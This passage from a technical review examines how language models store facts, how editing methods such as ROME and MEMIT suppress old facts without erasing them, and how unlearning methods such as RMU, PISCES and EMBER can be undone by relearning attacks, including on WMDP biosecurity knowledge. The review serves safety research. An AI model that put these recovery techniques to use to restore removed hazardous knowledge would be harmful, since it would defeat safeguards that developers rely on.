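A route is a sequence of layers through which the network can reach the answer, while a copy is a set of weights that holds the fact. Suppose that only layer 6 links Merkel to German, and that her name can reach layer 6 in a usable form through layers 2 and 4 or through layer 5. This network has two routes but only one copy, so erasing the link in layer 6 blocks both routes. If layers 4 and 12 each hold the link in another network, erasing it from layer 4 leaves a working copy in layer 12. The searches would find two paths in either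 network.

Hochman and colleagues conclude that the network stores facts in a distributed and highly redundant way. Most facts needed several layers, which is good evidence for distribution. The evidence for redundancy is weaker, partly because the 80.1 and 82.7 percent figures include every alternative path that is not identical to the main one, so the two paths may share layers. If the main path runs through layers 0, 2 and 4 and the alternative through layers 0, 7 and 14, damage to layer 0 breaks both. Damaging layer 0 would be a poor edit, because every other fact also depends on it, but the example shows that the number of routes does not determine how many places an editor has to change.

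The experiment doesn't rule out another kind of sharing, because lock and isolate control only the vectors at the name's position, while the last position runs through all its layers as usual. Geva's group found heads at the last position whose weights link subjects to answers. Both routes could deliver a vector that identifies Merkel, and the same late head could then supply "German". Hochman and colleagues have some evidence against this. They inserted vectors from each path into a prompt that makes a model repeat and describe an entity, which produced the full name for only 12.9 percent of LLaMA's main paths and 9.1 percent of Qwen's. Most paths therefore don't seem to work by identifying the person, although a late head may need less information than the model needs to reconstruct the whole name.

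Without a limit, the search tends to choose late layers even if earlier ones would do, because it always takes the longest jump that works. Hochman and colleagues tested how much their use of Gates's data mattered by feeding the skipped layers the vector from the last chosen layer instead. The number of steps in the alternative paths hardly changed, but in LLaMA their average end moved from layer 13.93 to layer 17.73. The depth of an alternative thus depends heavily on the test.

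Always taking the longest jump can also make the search miss a shorter path. If it jumps to layer 4 and then has to go through layers 5, 6 and 7 to reach layer 8, it never discovers that it could have jumped to layer 3 and from there directly to layer 8. The two searches also return at most two paths per prompt. Hochman and colleagues therefore regard their count as a lower bound on redundancy. It is a lower bound on the number of routes, but even a complete list of routes would not give the number of copies of the fact.

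It is also unclear whether the network uses the alternatives. Hochman and colleagues say that the deeper layers may play no part in enriching the name during a normal run, and that the paths through them could be leftovers from training. In their experiments, the researchers reroute the computation themselves by feeding a deep layer the output of a much earlier one. After an ordinary weight edit, the layers in between keep adding their own output, so the deep layer receives a quite different input. The backup heads in GPT-2 small increased their contribution without any such intervention. Patching shows that the network can compute the answer through an alternative path, but to learn whether that path takes over, an engineer would have to damage the main path's weights and run the model normally.

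### Contributions that add up

Earlier work on the readout describes a network that needs neither spare routes nor spare copies to survive a small ablation. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied 106 handwritten prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in the open model Pythia-2.8B. They split each attention head's contribution to the answer by the words it came from. Four groups of components at the last position favour "Italy":

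- Subject heads read the Colosseum's vector and raise words associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Some do so whatever the question, so a head may raise "basketball" when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country.
- Relation heads read "country" and raise many countries, with little regard for the subject.
- Mixed heads read both.
- MLP layers raise many countries, again without singling out the right one.

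Most of these mechanisms can't produce the answer alone, but they all raise the logit for "Italy". Chughtai and colleagues excluded several components that lowered the answer's logit, and found that across the dataset subject heads supplied 18 percent of it, relation heads 24 percent, mixed heads 27 percent and MLP layers 30 percent.

They illustrate the principle with a network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds a point if the number is divisible by 2, another adds a point if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The number 12 scores 0.5 and passes, while 8 scores −0.5 and fails. Removing either part makes 12 fail, so neither is a backup for the other. Their definition of additive recall also excludes two identical components that both raise the same answer, because the contributions have to differ in kind. Additive recall is therefore a form of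 distributed storage that does not imply redundant copies.

To test whether each group matters, Chughtai and colleagues removed only what it writes directly to the output, so that self-repair could not offset the loss. Removing the relation heads raised the model's average loss on the country prompts from 0.51 to about 4.1. If that is the usual cross-entropy loss, the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 60 percent to 2 percent. They conclude that losing any one group does significant harm, but the amount varies widely. Removing the subject heads raised the loss on sport prompts by only 17 percent, and removing the relation heads raised it on nutrient prompts by 11 percent. Because these figures leave out self-repair, a real deletion would probably do less damage than they suggest.

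The heads' roles are also less distinct in a larger model. In Pythia-6.9B, a relation head favoured the right sport for each player although it read only the words "plays the sport of". Chughtai and colleagues suspected that earlier heads had already moved information about the player to those words. When they blocked that transfer, the head favoured the same sports for every player. Information about a subject can therefore move early from the name to other words and reach the answer from there, by a route that an edit at the name may not affect.

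Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, tested additivity directly in four newer models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used facts that change with time, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the year determines whether the answer is Real Madrid or a later club. The year can influence the answer through the vector for Ronaldo's name, which takes it up in the early and middle layers, or through the last position, which attends to the year directly. Niwa and colleagues blocked attention to the year from all but chosen positions and measured how much each route increased the right club's margin over the wrong one.

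Let $G_S$ be the gain from the route through the subject, $G_L$ the gain from the direct route, and $G_{\text{both}}$ the gain with both open. If we start with both routes open and close one, the margin falls by $G_{\text{both}}$ minus the gain of the route that stays open. Closing both costs all of $G_{\text{both}}$. The interaction formula used earlier for pairs of ablations then becomes

$$I = G_{\text{both}} - (G_{\text{both}} - G_L) - (G_{\text{both}} - G_S) = G_S + G_L - G_{\text{both}}$$

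The two routes mostly add evidence rather than substitute for each other. If either route were sufficient alone, each single gain and the interaction would equal $G_{\text{both}}$, but the measured interaction was close to zero. The two single gains summed to within 5 percent of the joint gain in three models and fell 7 percent short of it in the fourth. Among the prompts that either route helped, 73 to 82 percent gained from both.

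This supports additive recall for the year's contribution to the answer, but does not show where the model stores the facts about Ronaldo's clubs. Niwa and colleagues use "route" to mean a path that information takes, not a separate set of components. They tested only one English prompt format, in which the year comes first. The route through the subject supplied 64 to 75 percent of the gain for questions about which office a person held, but only 20 to 46 percent for questions about a player's team. An edit that stopped the model from combining a name with a year would therefore probably disrupt answers about politicians' offices more than answers about footballers' clubs.

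## What a localized weight edit does to the old fact

An engineer can make a model answer "French" instead of "German" for Merkel's mother tongue by changing weights in one MLP layer. Hochman's group found that the network can compute "German" along several paths through its layers, so it is surprising that such a small edit works. The best explanation so far is that the edit overpowers the old fact without erasing it.

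### Finding a layer and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the best-known editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They chose where to edit by causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same prompt. The first run is normal, and the researcher records every activation. In the second, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, so the model usually no longer gives the right answer. The third run repeats the second but restores one recorded activation, at one layer and one position. If the right answer's probability recovers, that activation carried information used to produce the answer.

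On 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the right answer's probability in GPT-2 XL by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring an MLP layer's output recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring an attention layer's output recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts at the last token of the name. They also conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact equally well.

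ROME edits the last matrix $W$ of one such layer, using a key and a value. The key $k_*$ is the internal pattern by which the layer recognizes Merkel, averaged over 50 short random openings before her name. The value $v_*$ is the output the layer should give in response. ROME finds it by gradient descent, searching for a vector that makes the whole model complete the prompt with "French" while changing its continuations of "Angela Merkel is a" as little as possible. It then sets

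$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The added matrix is one column times one row, so it has rank one. The column $v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the output we want and the layer's current output. The row measures how closely an incoming pattern resembles Merkel's. $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which patterns the layer commonly receives, and including it reduces the edit's effect on those patterns. If $C$ is the identity matrix, we get the weight-rewriting formula from the first section.

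Meng and colleagues tested ROME by editing false facts from their CounterFact collection, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", into GPT-2 XL. After the edits, the new answer was more probable than the old one on practically every original prompt and on 96 percent of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, the old answer remained more probable on 75 percent of prompts, compared with 78 percent before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer changed the original answer just as reliably, but that figure for similar subjects fell to 40 percent.

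Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts and several layers. Their method, MEMIT, first calculates how the stream at the name must change by the end of a chosen range of layers. In GPT-J the range is layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change, layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After each step MEMIT recomputes the later layers' inputs, because the edit has altered them. The update to each layer is

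$$\Delta = R\,K^{\top}\,(C_0 + KK^{\top})^{-1}$$

where the columns of $K$ are the keys of all the facts in the batch, the columns of $R$ are the gaps between wanted and current outputs, and $C_0$ describes the layer's existing keys, weighted by how strongly the engineer wants to protect them. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between the two methods: ROME forces the layer to return the new value exactly, while MEMIT accepts the closest fit. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT's new answers ranked first on 96.7 percent of prompts. When Meng's group applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, the figure was 21 percent.

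### How one layer can outvote the others

ROME searches for $v_*$ while the rest of the network, including any other routes to "German", runs as usual, so the search favours a signal strong enough to outweigh those routes. Suppose that four layers each supply 2.5 points for "German", and that "French" starts with 3 points. ROME changes one layer so that it adds 9 points to "French" and nothing to "German". "French" now leads by 12 to 7.5, although three of the four contributions to "German" are still there. Replacing an answer can therefore be much easier than removing it, which in this example would have meant changing all four layers.

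If this is how edits work, the best place for an edit need not be where the model stores the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they used causal tracing to estimate how much each MLP layer contributed to recalling it, then applied ROME at each of nine layers in turn. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, edits worked slightly worse for facts that tracing placed there (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

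Those two percentages make the result look stronger than it is. ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from that layer, and tracing had little left to explain. The broader tests are more convincing. Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and tested five editing goals, including making the true answer less probable without supplying a new one. Here the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, which left more room for tracing to help, but tracing added at most 3.2 points. It helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject's name, which is nearly the same setup that tracing uses.

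Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact though only some do, which would let an edit in one layer override what other layers add. They did not test this, and they note that swapping layers in a transformer usually does great damage, which counts against the idea. They measure success by the probability of particular answers, even when the goal is erasure. Their results therefore show that the place where tracing finds a fact is a poor guide to where to edit to change the model's output, but not whether the old fact is still in the weights.

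### One mask for thousands of edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for the old facts directly. They used ROME to make thousands of separate edits, each to the same layer of the original model, and trained a single binary mask on all the resulting versions of the weight matrix. The mask keeps some of the edited weights and sets the rest to zero. Setting a weight to zero removes both the edit and whatever the weight held before.

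The training rewarded masks that made the old answer more probable than the new one, zeroed few weights, and kept the output close to the unedited model's. Holmov and colleagues trained the mask on 3,000 ROME edits and tested it on 1,700 others about the same ten relations, such as a person's mother tongue. For MEMIT, they edited 1,000 facts in one batch, trained the mask only on the last edited layer, and tested it on a batch of 1,000 different facts.

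| | Weights zeroed in the masked layer | Old answer beats new one, edited model | Old answer beats new one, with mask, unseen edits | Same top word as the unedited model, with mask, unseen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 0.2% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 0.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 1.7% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 7.2% | 74% | 78% |
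| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 0.2% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 0.0% | 70% | 60% |

Guessing between the two answers would score 50 percent in the fourth column. The highest achievable score may also be below 100 percent, since in Meng's tests of ROME the unedited GPT-2 XL gave the true answer the higher probability on only about 78 percent of CounterFact prompts. If the samples are comparable, the mask restored nearly all it could in that model. On 1,000 edits about ten relations that were absent from training, the old answer won in 77 percent of cases in GPT-2 XL but only 59 percent in LLaMA. The mask therefore captures something that many edits share, though less completely in the newer model.

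Holmov and colleagues attribute the results to what they call overattention. In their account, the edited MLP layer writes an unusually strong signal into the stream, and later attention layers pass on far more of it than they normally would, so the model gives the new answer. The later MLP layers still process the original fact but contribute too little to decide the answer. To check this, they split the logit into each layer's contribution. In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised the edited layer's contribution from 0.13 to 4.55 points, and the contributions of attention layers soon after it also jumped. In LLaMA, the edited layer's contribution changed only modestly, and the jump came much later, in attention layers 19 to 21. In both models, the contributions of most later MLP layers followed roughly the same course for the old and new answers. The mask removed the jumps in attention and left most MLP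 contributions close to those in the unedited model.

These measurements are better evidence of an oversized signal than of excess attention. An attention layer can add more to a logit because its heads attend more to the name, or because they attend as before and copy a larger vector, and splitting the logit cannot distinguish the two. Holmov and colleagues do cite earlier work that found raised attention scores in edited models. The similar MLP curves are also weak evidence that those layers still process the old fact in particular, since layers with no influence on the choice between the two answers could produce the same curves.

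Holmov and colleagues also kept the mask in place while using ROME to insert new facts, and the success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent. They conclude that edits need the masked weights. This seems right for more than half of the edits, but 38 percent succeeded without those weights. The test is also biased towards the mask, because its training selected weights whose removal makes ROME edits fail in this layer, and ROME could not edit a different layer.

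### Where the restored answer comes from

ROME adds a matrix to $W$ and deletes nothing, so anyone who knows the added matrix can subtract it and recover $W$ exactly. This would be true even if the edited layer were the only place in the network that linked Merkel to German. The return of an old answer therefore doesn't by itself show that the network holds a second copy of the fact outside the edited layer.

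Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* that an edit can be reversed without knowing the added matrix, the original weights or the edited fact. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's update is so large that the biggest piece of the edited matrix is almost the same as the update (a similarity of 0.98). With that piece deleted, the model's next word matched the unedited model's in 87 percent of 310 cases.

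| | Original next word returns after deleting the largest piece | Best result after deleting up to 15 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87% | about 94% |
| GPT-J | 32% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 5% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% | 63% |

In newer models the update is spread over several pieces, so an engineer has to delete more of them, and each deletion may also remove some of the original matrix's contents. The high rates in the older models can be explained without assuming that copies of the facts exist elsewhere.

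Several of Holmov's measurements better distinguish a simple reversal of the edit from a fact that survived it. The mask learned nothing about the 1,700 test facts during training, so the information that restores "German" as the top answer has to come from the network's own weights. This supports the claim that the edit did not erase the fact, but that information could come from the original weights in the edited layer, most of which the mask leaves in place.

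The mask also doesn't work by cancelling the largest changes. Only 18 percent of the weights it zeroed in GPT-2 XL were among those that ROME had changed most. The average size of the change was 18.47 over the whole matrix and 1.85 at the masked positions. If these figures are norms over each set of positions, a random tenth of the weights would give about 5.8, so the masked changes are still unusually small. Most of ROME's update therefore survived the masking, yet the model still gave the old answer. The MEMIT results support the same conclusion. MEMIT had changed five layers of GPT-2 XL, and the mask zeroed under 1 percent of the edited weights, all in the last of the five, so the other four layers kept their whole update.

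These results show that an edit can fail while most of it is still in the weights, but they do not show where the old fact is stored. A comparison with simpler ways of choosing weights comes closer to locating it. When Holmov and colleagues selected the largest weights in the edited matrix, setting them to zero reversed far more edits than restoring their original values. If the old answer depended mainly on those weights, restoring them should have worked at least as well as zeroing them. Removing whole groups of weights reversed 90 percent of edits only when the groups made up 90 to 100 percent of the matrix. If that figure holds for zeroing as well as for restoring, the old answer returned with almost none of the edited layer's output left, so it must have come from other layers.

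A more direct test would feed the rest of the network the edited layer's output for a different person, much as Hochman's group did with Bill Gates, and check whether "German" returns. It is well established that ROME and MEMIT leave the old fact recoverable. It is plausible, but not yet shown, that a good part of that fact lies outside the layers they edit.

### Facts the edit does not reach

An edit that replaced a fact should also change what follows from it. Meng's group had already noted that ROME works in only one direction, so changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs a second edit. Holmov and colleagues cite four studies from 2023 and 2024 in which edits failed to reach related facts or distorted them. They argue that if an edit moved the capital of France from Paris to Lyon, the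 model should describe a world in which Lyon is the capital whenever the question comes up. They attribute the failure to suppression, meaning that the original facts remain in the network and the edit only keeps one of them from surfacing.

A simpler reason the old fact can survive is that ROME's update responds to one key. This would apply even if the edit had completely overwritten the layer's old value. If the edit concerns France, a prompt that begins with "Paris" produces a different key, and the layer returns nearly the same output as before, because ROME is designed to leave other subjects alone. An edit that doesn't spread is therefore good evidence that ROME changes a single association, but weak evidence about what happened to the old one.

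Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, make a more basic criticism. They suspect that edits work like adversarial attacks, which find a cheap way to push a network toward a chosen output without changing what the input means. They applied nine recent methods, including MEMIT, to Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, making 2,000 edits from each of four datasets in batches of 100. One edit changed the mother language of Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Liu and colleagues then gave the model a negated prompt, "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", to which "English" is now a wrong answer. They also reversed the design by training the edit on the negated sentence and testing it on the plain one. For MEMIT in Llama, the new word came out this often:

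| Dataset | Plain edit, plain prompt | Plain edit, negated prompt | Negated edit, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (multi-edit version) | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% |

Liu and colleagues report that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, but their Wiki-Counterfact results don't fit that description. There, negating the prompt after a plain edit cut how often Llama gave the new word from 65–78 percent to 4–8 percent, depending on the method. In Qwen edited with MEMIT, the rate fell from 58 to 15 percent. The main results also don't show how often the unedited model completes the negated sentence with "French". If it often does, part of the failure lies in how these models handle "not" and has little to do with editing.

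The location of the edit also explains much of the pattern. These methods change the layer's output at the last token of the name, and a language model processes text from left to right. When the model reaches "Darrieux", its internal state is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not", so the edited layer adds the same vector in both cases. Only later components can take the negation into account, and a vector strong enough to override every other route to the answer may also be too strong for them to counteract.

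The conventional scores hold up. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the original tests of AlphaEdit, one of Liu's nine methods, which protects other knowledge by restricting each update to directions that a sample of that knowledge doesn't use. After 2,000 edits to LLaMA 3 8B, the new answer scored higher than the old one on 99 percent of original prompts and 93 percent of rephrased ones, in line with the original claims. On similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the score fell from 89 to 69 percent, and the protection weakened after about 5,000 edits. These tests measure whether the new answer appears when it should and how much the edit disturbs similar subjects, but not whether the model treats the new fact as true.

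Liu's other test does check this, by asking the edited model whether statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" are true. In Qwen, MEMIT had produced the new answer on 93 percent of the CounterFact prompts, but the model accepted the matching statement only 37 percent of the time. On Wiki-Counterfact the two figures were 58 and 14 percent. On ZsRE, about half of the judgements were right, which is what random guessing would give. On the first two datasets, then, the edited models mostly rejected the claims they had just learned to complete. A model that still relied on the old fact would do this, but so would one that tends to answer "false" to any statement. Asking whether the old fact is true would distinguish them, since only the first would answer "true".

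## Unlearning methods and the tests of whether knowledge is gone

ROME and MEMIT need a list of facts and a new answer for each. A developer who wants to remove a model's knowledge of how to grow pathogens has no such list and no use for false answers. Unlearning methods instead train the model further on texts, using a forget set that contains the knowledge to remove and a retain set that represents everything the model should keep.

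### Gradient difference

In ordinary training, the loss for one word is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. Training changes the weights so that this loss falls. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{GD}} = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how strongly the retain set counts. With $\alpha = 0$ the method becomes plain gradient ascent.

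The retain term matters because the forget term has no natural stopping point. Ordinary training pushes a word's logit up in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the word's probability, and gradient ascent pushes it down in the same proportion. Ordinary training therefore slows down as $p$ approaches 1, whereas gradient ascent speeds up as $p$ approaches 0. The push is 0.1 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.99 at $p = 0.01$, so gradient ascent pushes hardest on answers that the model has already stopped giving. In one experiment, *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) used a loss based on $\log(1-p)$ instead, because it was more stable and had fewer side effects. With that loss, the push is proportional to $p$, so it shrinks as the answer becomes less likely.

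Unlearning also sometimes ruins a model's general abilities. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to penalizing every token of the forget set, including common words that the model needs for all kinds of text.

Gradient difference can change any weight in the network, but its loss depends only on the output, and there is some evidence that such losses mostly change how the network reads out a fact. When Guo's group trained a mask to zero weights until a model lost certain facts, the mask removed a larger share of the components that extract the answer than of the MLP layers that look the fact up. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, compared activations before and after unlearning and found that the activations changed mainly in the later layers. They mainly used a method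 that trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer, so the result may not carry over fully to gradient difference.

### RMU

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) operates on the residual stream rather than the output. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced it along with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

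The engineer first draws a vector $u$ with random entries between 0 and 1, scales it to length one and keeps it fixed. On forget texts, training moves the stream vector $h_{\text{new}}(t)$ of every token $t$ after a chosen layer $\ell$ towards $c\,u$, where the number $c$ sets the length of the target. On retain texts, training keeps the vector close to $h_{\text{old}}(t)$, its value in a frozen copy of the original model:

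$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\|h_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,u\|^2 \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\|h_{\text{new}}(t) - h_{\text{old}}(t)\|^2$$

The total loss is $L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$, and only the weights of layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$ change. If the forget loss reached zero, every token of a text about pathogens would have the same vector after layer $\ell$, so these vectors would no longer distinguish one pathogen from another. Li and colleagues report that later layers also have difficulty processing these vectors because they are longer.

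| | Biosecurity questions, before and after | Cybersecurity questions, before and after | General knowledge (MMLU), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Guessing scores 25 percent on all of these tests. Losses on MMLU, an exam that covers many school and professional subjects, are small overall but large on introductory virology and computer security. The retain set was general encyclopedia text, so training had no information about where hazardous virology ends and ordinary virology begins.

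RMU leaves every layer above $\ell$ unchanged, so the model's weights may still contain much of what it knew. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than it unlearns it.

### Editing the parts that seem to hold the knowledge

RMU is already localized, since it changes only three layers, but Li and colleagues used those layers because training them was enough to lower the scores, not because they had traced the knowledge there. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes a related criticism, that RMU pushes activations in a random direction regardless of what they encode.

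Guo and colleagues tested whether a better choice of layers makes a change last longer. They fine-tuned Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to name a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, picked from a dataset of 1,567 athletes in three sports. Each run fine-tuned only one set of components. One set came from causal tracing, which Meng's group had used to choose a layer for ROME. Another was the MLP layers that add the sport to the athlete's vector. To find these lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the sport from the activations after a given layer, and chose the layers over which the probes' accuracy rose steeply.

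When Guo and colleagues asked about the sports in multiple-choice form, only the edits to the lookup layers still worked to a meaningful degree. They then retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. After edits guided by causal tracing, the models recovered as much as 63 percent of the forgotten facts, compared with about 20 percent after edits to the lookup layers. If these figures are plain accuracies, 20 percent is below the 33 percent expected from guessing among three sports, so the retraining brought back very little.

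This complicates the finding by Hase's group that localization is a poor guide to where to edit. Guo and colleagues agree about causal tracing, which often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model, but they find that the choice of layers matters when they test what survives an edit. But their relearning evidence comes from only one attribute with three possible values, because the other tasks could not distinguish the methods. When the edit moved every basketball player to golf, relearning half of the players restored the rest, as one would expect. On CounterFact, no model recovered anything, whichever components had been edited.

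A finer method edits individual vectors in the weights and needs no fine-tuning. The output of an MLP layer is a sum of fixed vectors $v_i$, one per neuron, each multiplied by the neuron's activation $a_i$ on the current text:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i\,v_i$$

One $v_i$ often mixes several unrelated concepts. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Their method, PISCES, writes each $v_i$ as a sum of feature directions with strengths $m_f^i$. It scores the words in the model's vocabulary against every feature direction and selects the directions whose highest- or lowest-scoring words belong to the target concept, such as Harry Potter. A person then checks the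 selection.

Let $\hat m_f$ be the greatest strength of feature $f$ in any neuron's vector. PISCES finds every vector in which the strength of $f$ is at least a fraction $\tau$ of $\hat m_f$ and changes that strength to $-\mu\,\hat m_f$. If $\hat m_f$ is 5, $\tau$ is 0.5 and $\mu$ is 1, the threshold is 2.5, so a strength of 4 becomes −5. A neuron that used to add Harry Potter content to the stream now subtracts it. PISCES therefore combines erasure with a block, and a test of the answers alone can't show how much each contributes.

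Gur-Arieh and colleagues give scores as a percentage of the original model's. In Gemma-2-2B, PISCES left 14 percent of the accuracy on the target concept and 84 percent on related subjects, compared with 22 and 77 percent for RMU. After relearning, accuracy on the concept returned to 79 percent with RMU and 85 percent with ELM, another fine-tuning method. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that PISCES is 28 to 38 percent more robust than existing methods. MEMIT scored only 52 percent after relearning, but it had also cut general knowledge to 57 percent of its original level, so a low score after relearning can mean that the model has become worse overall.

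Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, argue that these methods overlook the vectors with which tokens enter the network. The embedding matrix holds one such vector $e_t$ for each token $t$, and the vectors for "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "wand" may share directions that already encode the concept. Their method, EMBER, splits the vectors into shared features $z_i$ with coefficients $Y_{i,t}$ and subtracts the set $F_C$ of features that belong to the concept:

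$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F_C} Y_{i,t}\,z_i$$

The edit changes at most 0.14 percent of the vocabulary for any concept. Setting $\delta = 1$ removes exactly the part that the method attributes to the concept. Suslik and colleagues found that larger values often work better. These values also add a push in the opposite direction, as PISCES does.

On 18 concepts, adding EMBER to RMU and to a second method, CRISP, lowered accuracy after relearning by 31 to 33 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and by 16 to 24 percent in Gemma-2-2B. Combining EMBER with a feature-based edit of the MLP layers brought Llama's accuracy after relearning down to 35 percent, compared with 70 to 76 percent for earlier methods and 25 percent for guessing. Replacing the same tokens' embeddings with noise or an average reduced the model's knowledge of the concept much less, so EMBER's effect depends on which part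 of the embedding it removes. It is unclear whether EMBER erases knowledge held in the embeddings or stops the concept's name from activating the MLP weights that hold it. If it only blocked activation, relearning would probably undo it more easily.

The relearning scores in these three studies are not comparable because each group retrained differently. Suslik and colleagues fine-tuned on a small set of paragraphs about the concept. Such paragraphs can contain facts that help answer the test questions, in which case the score would overstate how much knowledge survived. By contrast, brief retraining can miss knowledge that longer retraining would recover.

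### A definition of removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal without reference to any particular test. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948. Now imagine a second world in which the organization began in 1949 and the training texts gave that year. If unlearning has removed the fact, the resulting weights should not differ predictably between the two worlds. Treat the answer $Y$ and the trained weights $\theta$ as random variables and let $U$ be the unlearning process. Then $U$ fully removes the information if and only if

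$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

Mutual information, $I$, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If the answer is one of two equally likely years, learning it provides one bit of information. When the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero, someone with unlimited time to study the weights can do no better than guess at random. If that person can pick the right year 90 percent of the time, the weights still contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the answer.

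A model can fail this criterion even if it never gives the right answer. Suppose gradient ascent has made "1948" far less probable than any other year. Anyone who ranks the years by probability will see that 1948 ranks last, whereas in the other world 1949 would rank last. The weights therefore still encode the answer. The criterion does not apply to facts that can be guessed from others, such as Merkel's mother tongue.

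Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, because it would take many training runs in both worlds and the best possible guesser. But any successful recovery is evidence that the mutual information is above zero.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger turn the criterion into a contest between a developer and an attacker. The developer chooses facts that are independent of one another and unlearns all of them. The attacker gets the unlearned weights and some of the facts, the set $T$, and tries to recover the others, the set $V$. A good unlearning method leaves even the strongest attacker with low accuracy on $V$:

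$$U^* = \arg\min_U \max_{\text{Attack}} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T \cup V}(\theta))\big)\Big]$$

The facts in $V$ cannot be inferred from those in $T$, so any answers in $V$ that the model recovers must come from its weights. The attack is ordinary fine-tuning on $T$. It can reverse a general tendency to withhold the unlearned facts, including for facts that the attacker never showed the model.

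The hardest part is finding independent facts. One dataset pairs twentieth-century events with their years. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 does not help date the release of Pac-Man. For a second dataset, Deeb and Roger removed skill-based and overlapping questions from WMDP, leaving 785 of 3,260. A third groups MMLU subjects into categories that share little information. Each dataset has five parts of 157 questions, with four parts (628 questions) for retraining and one for testing.

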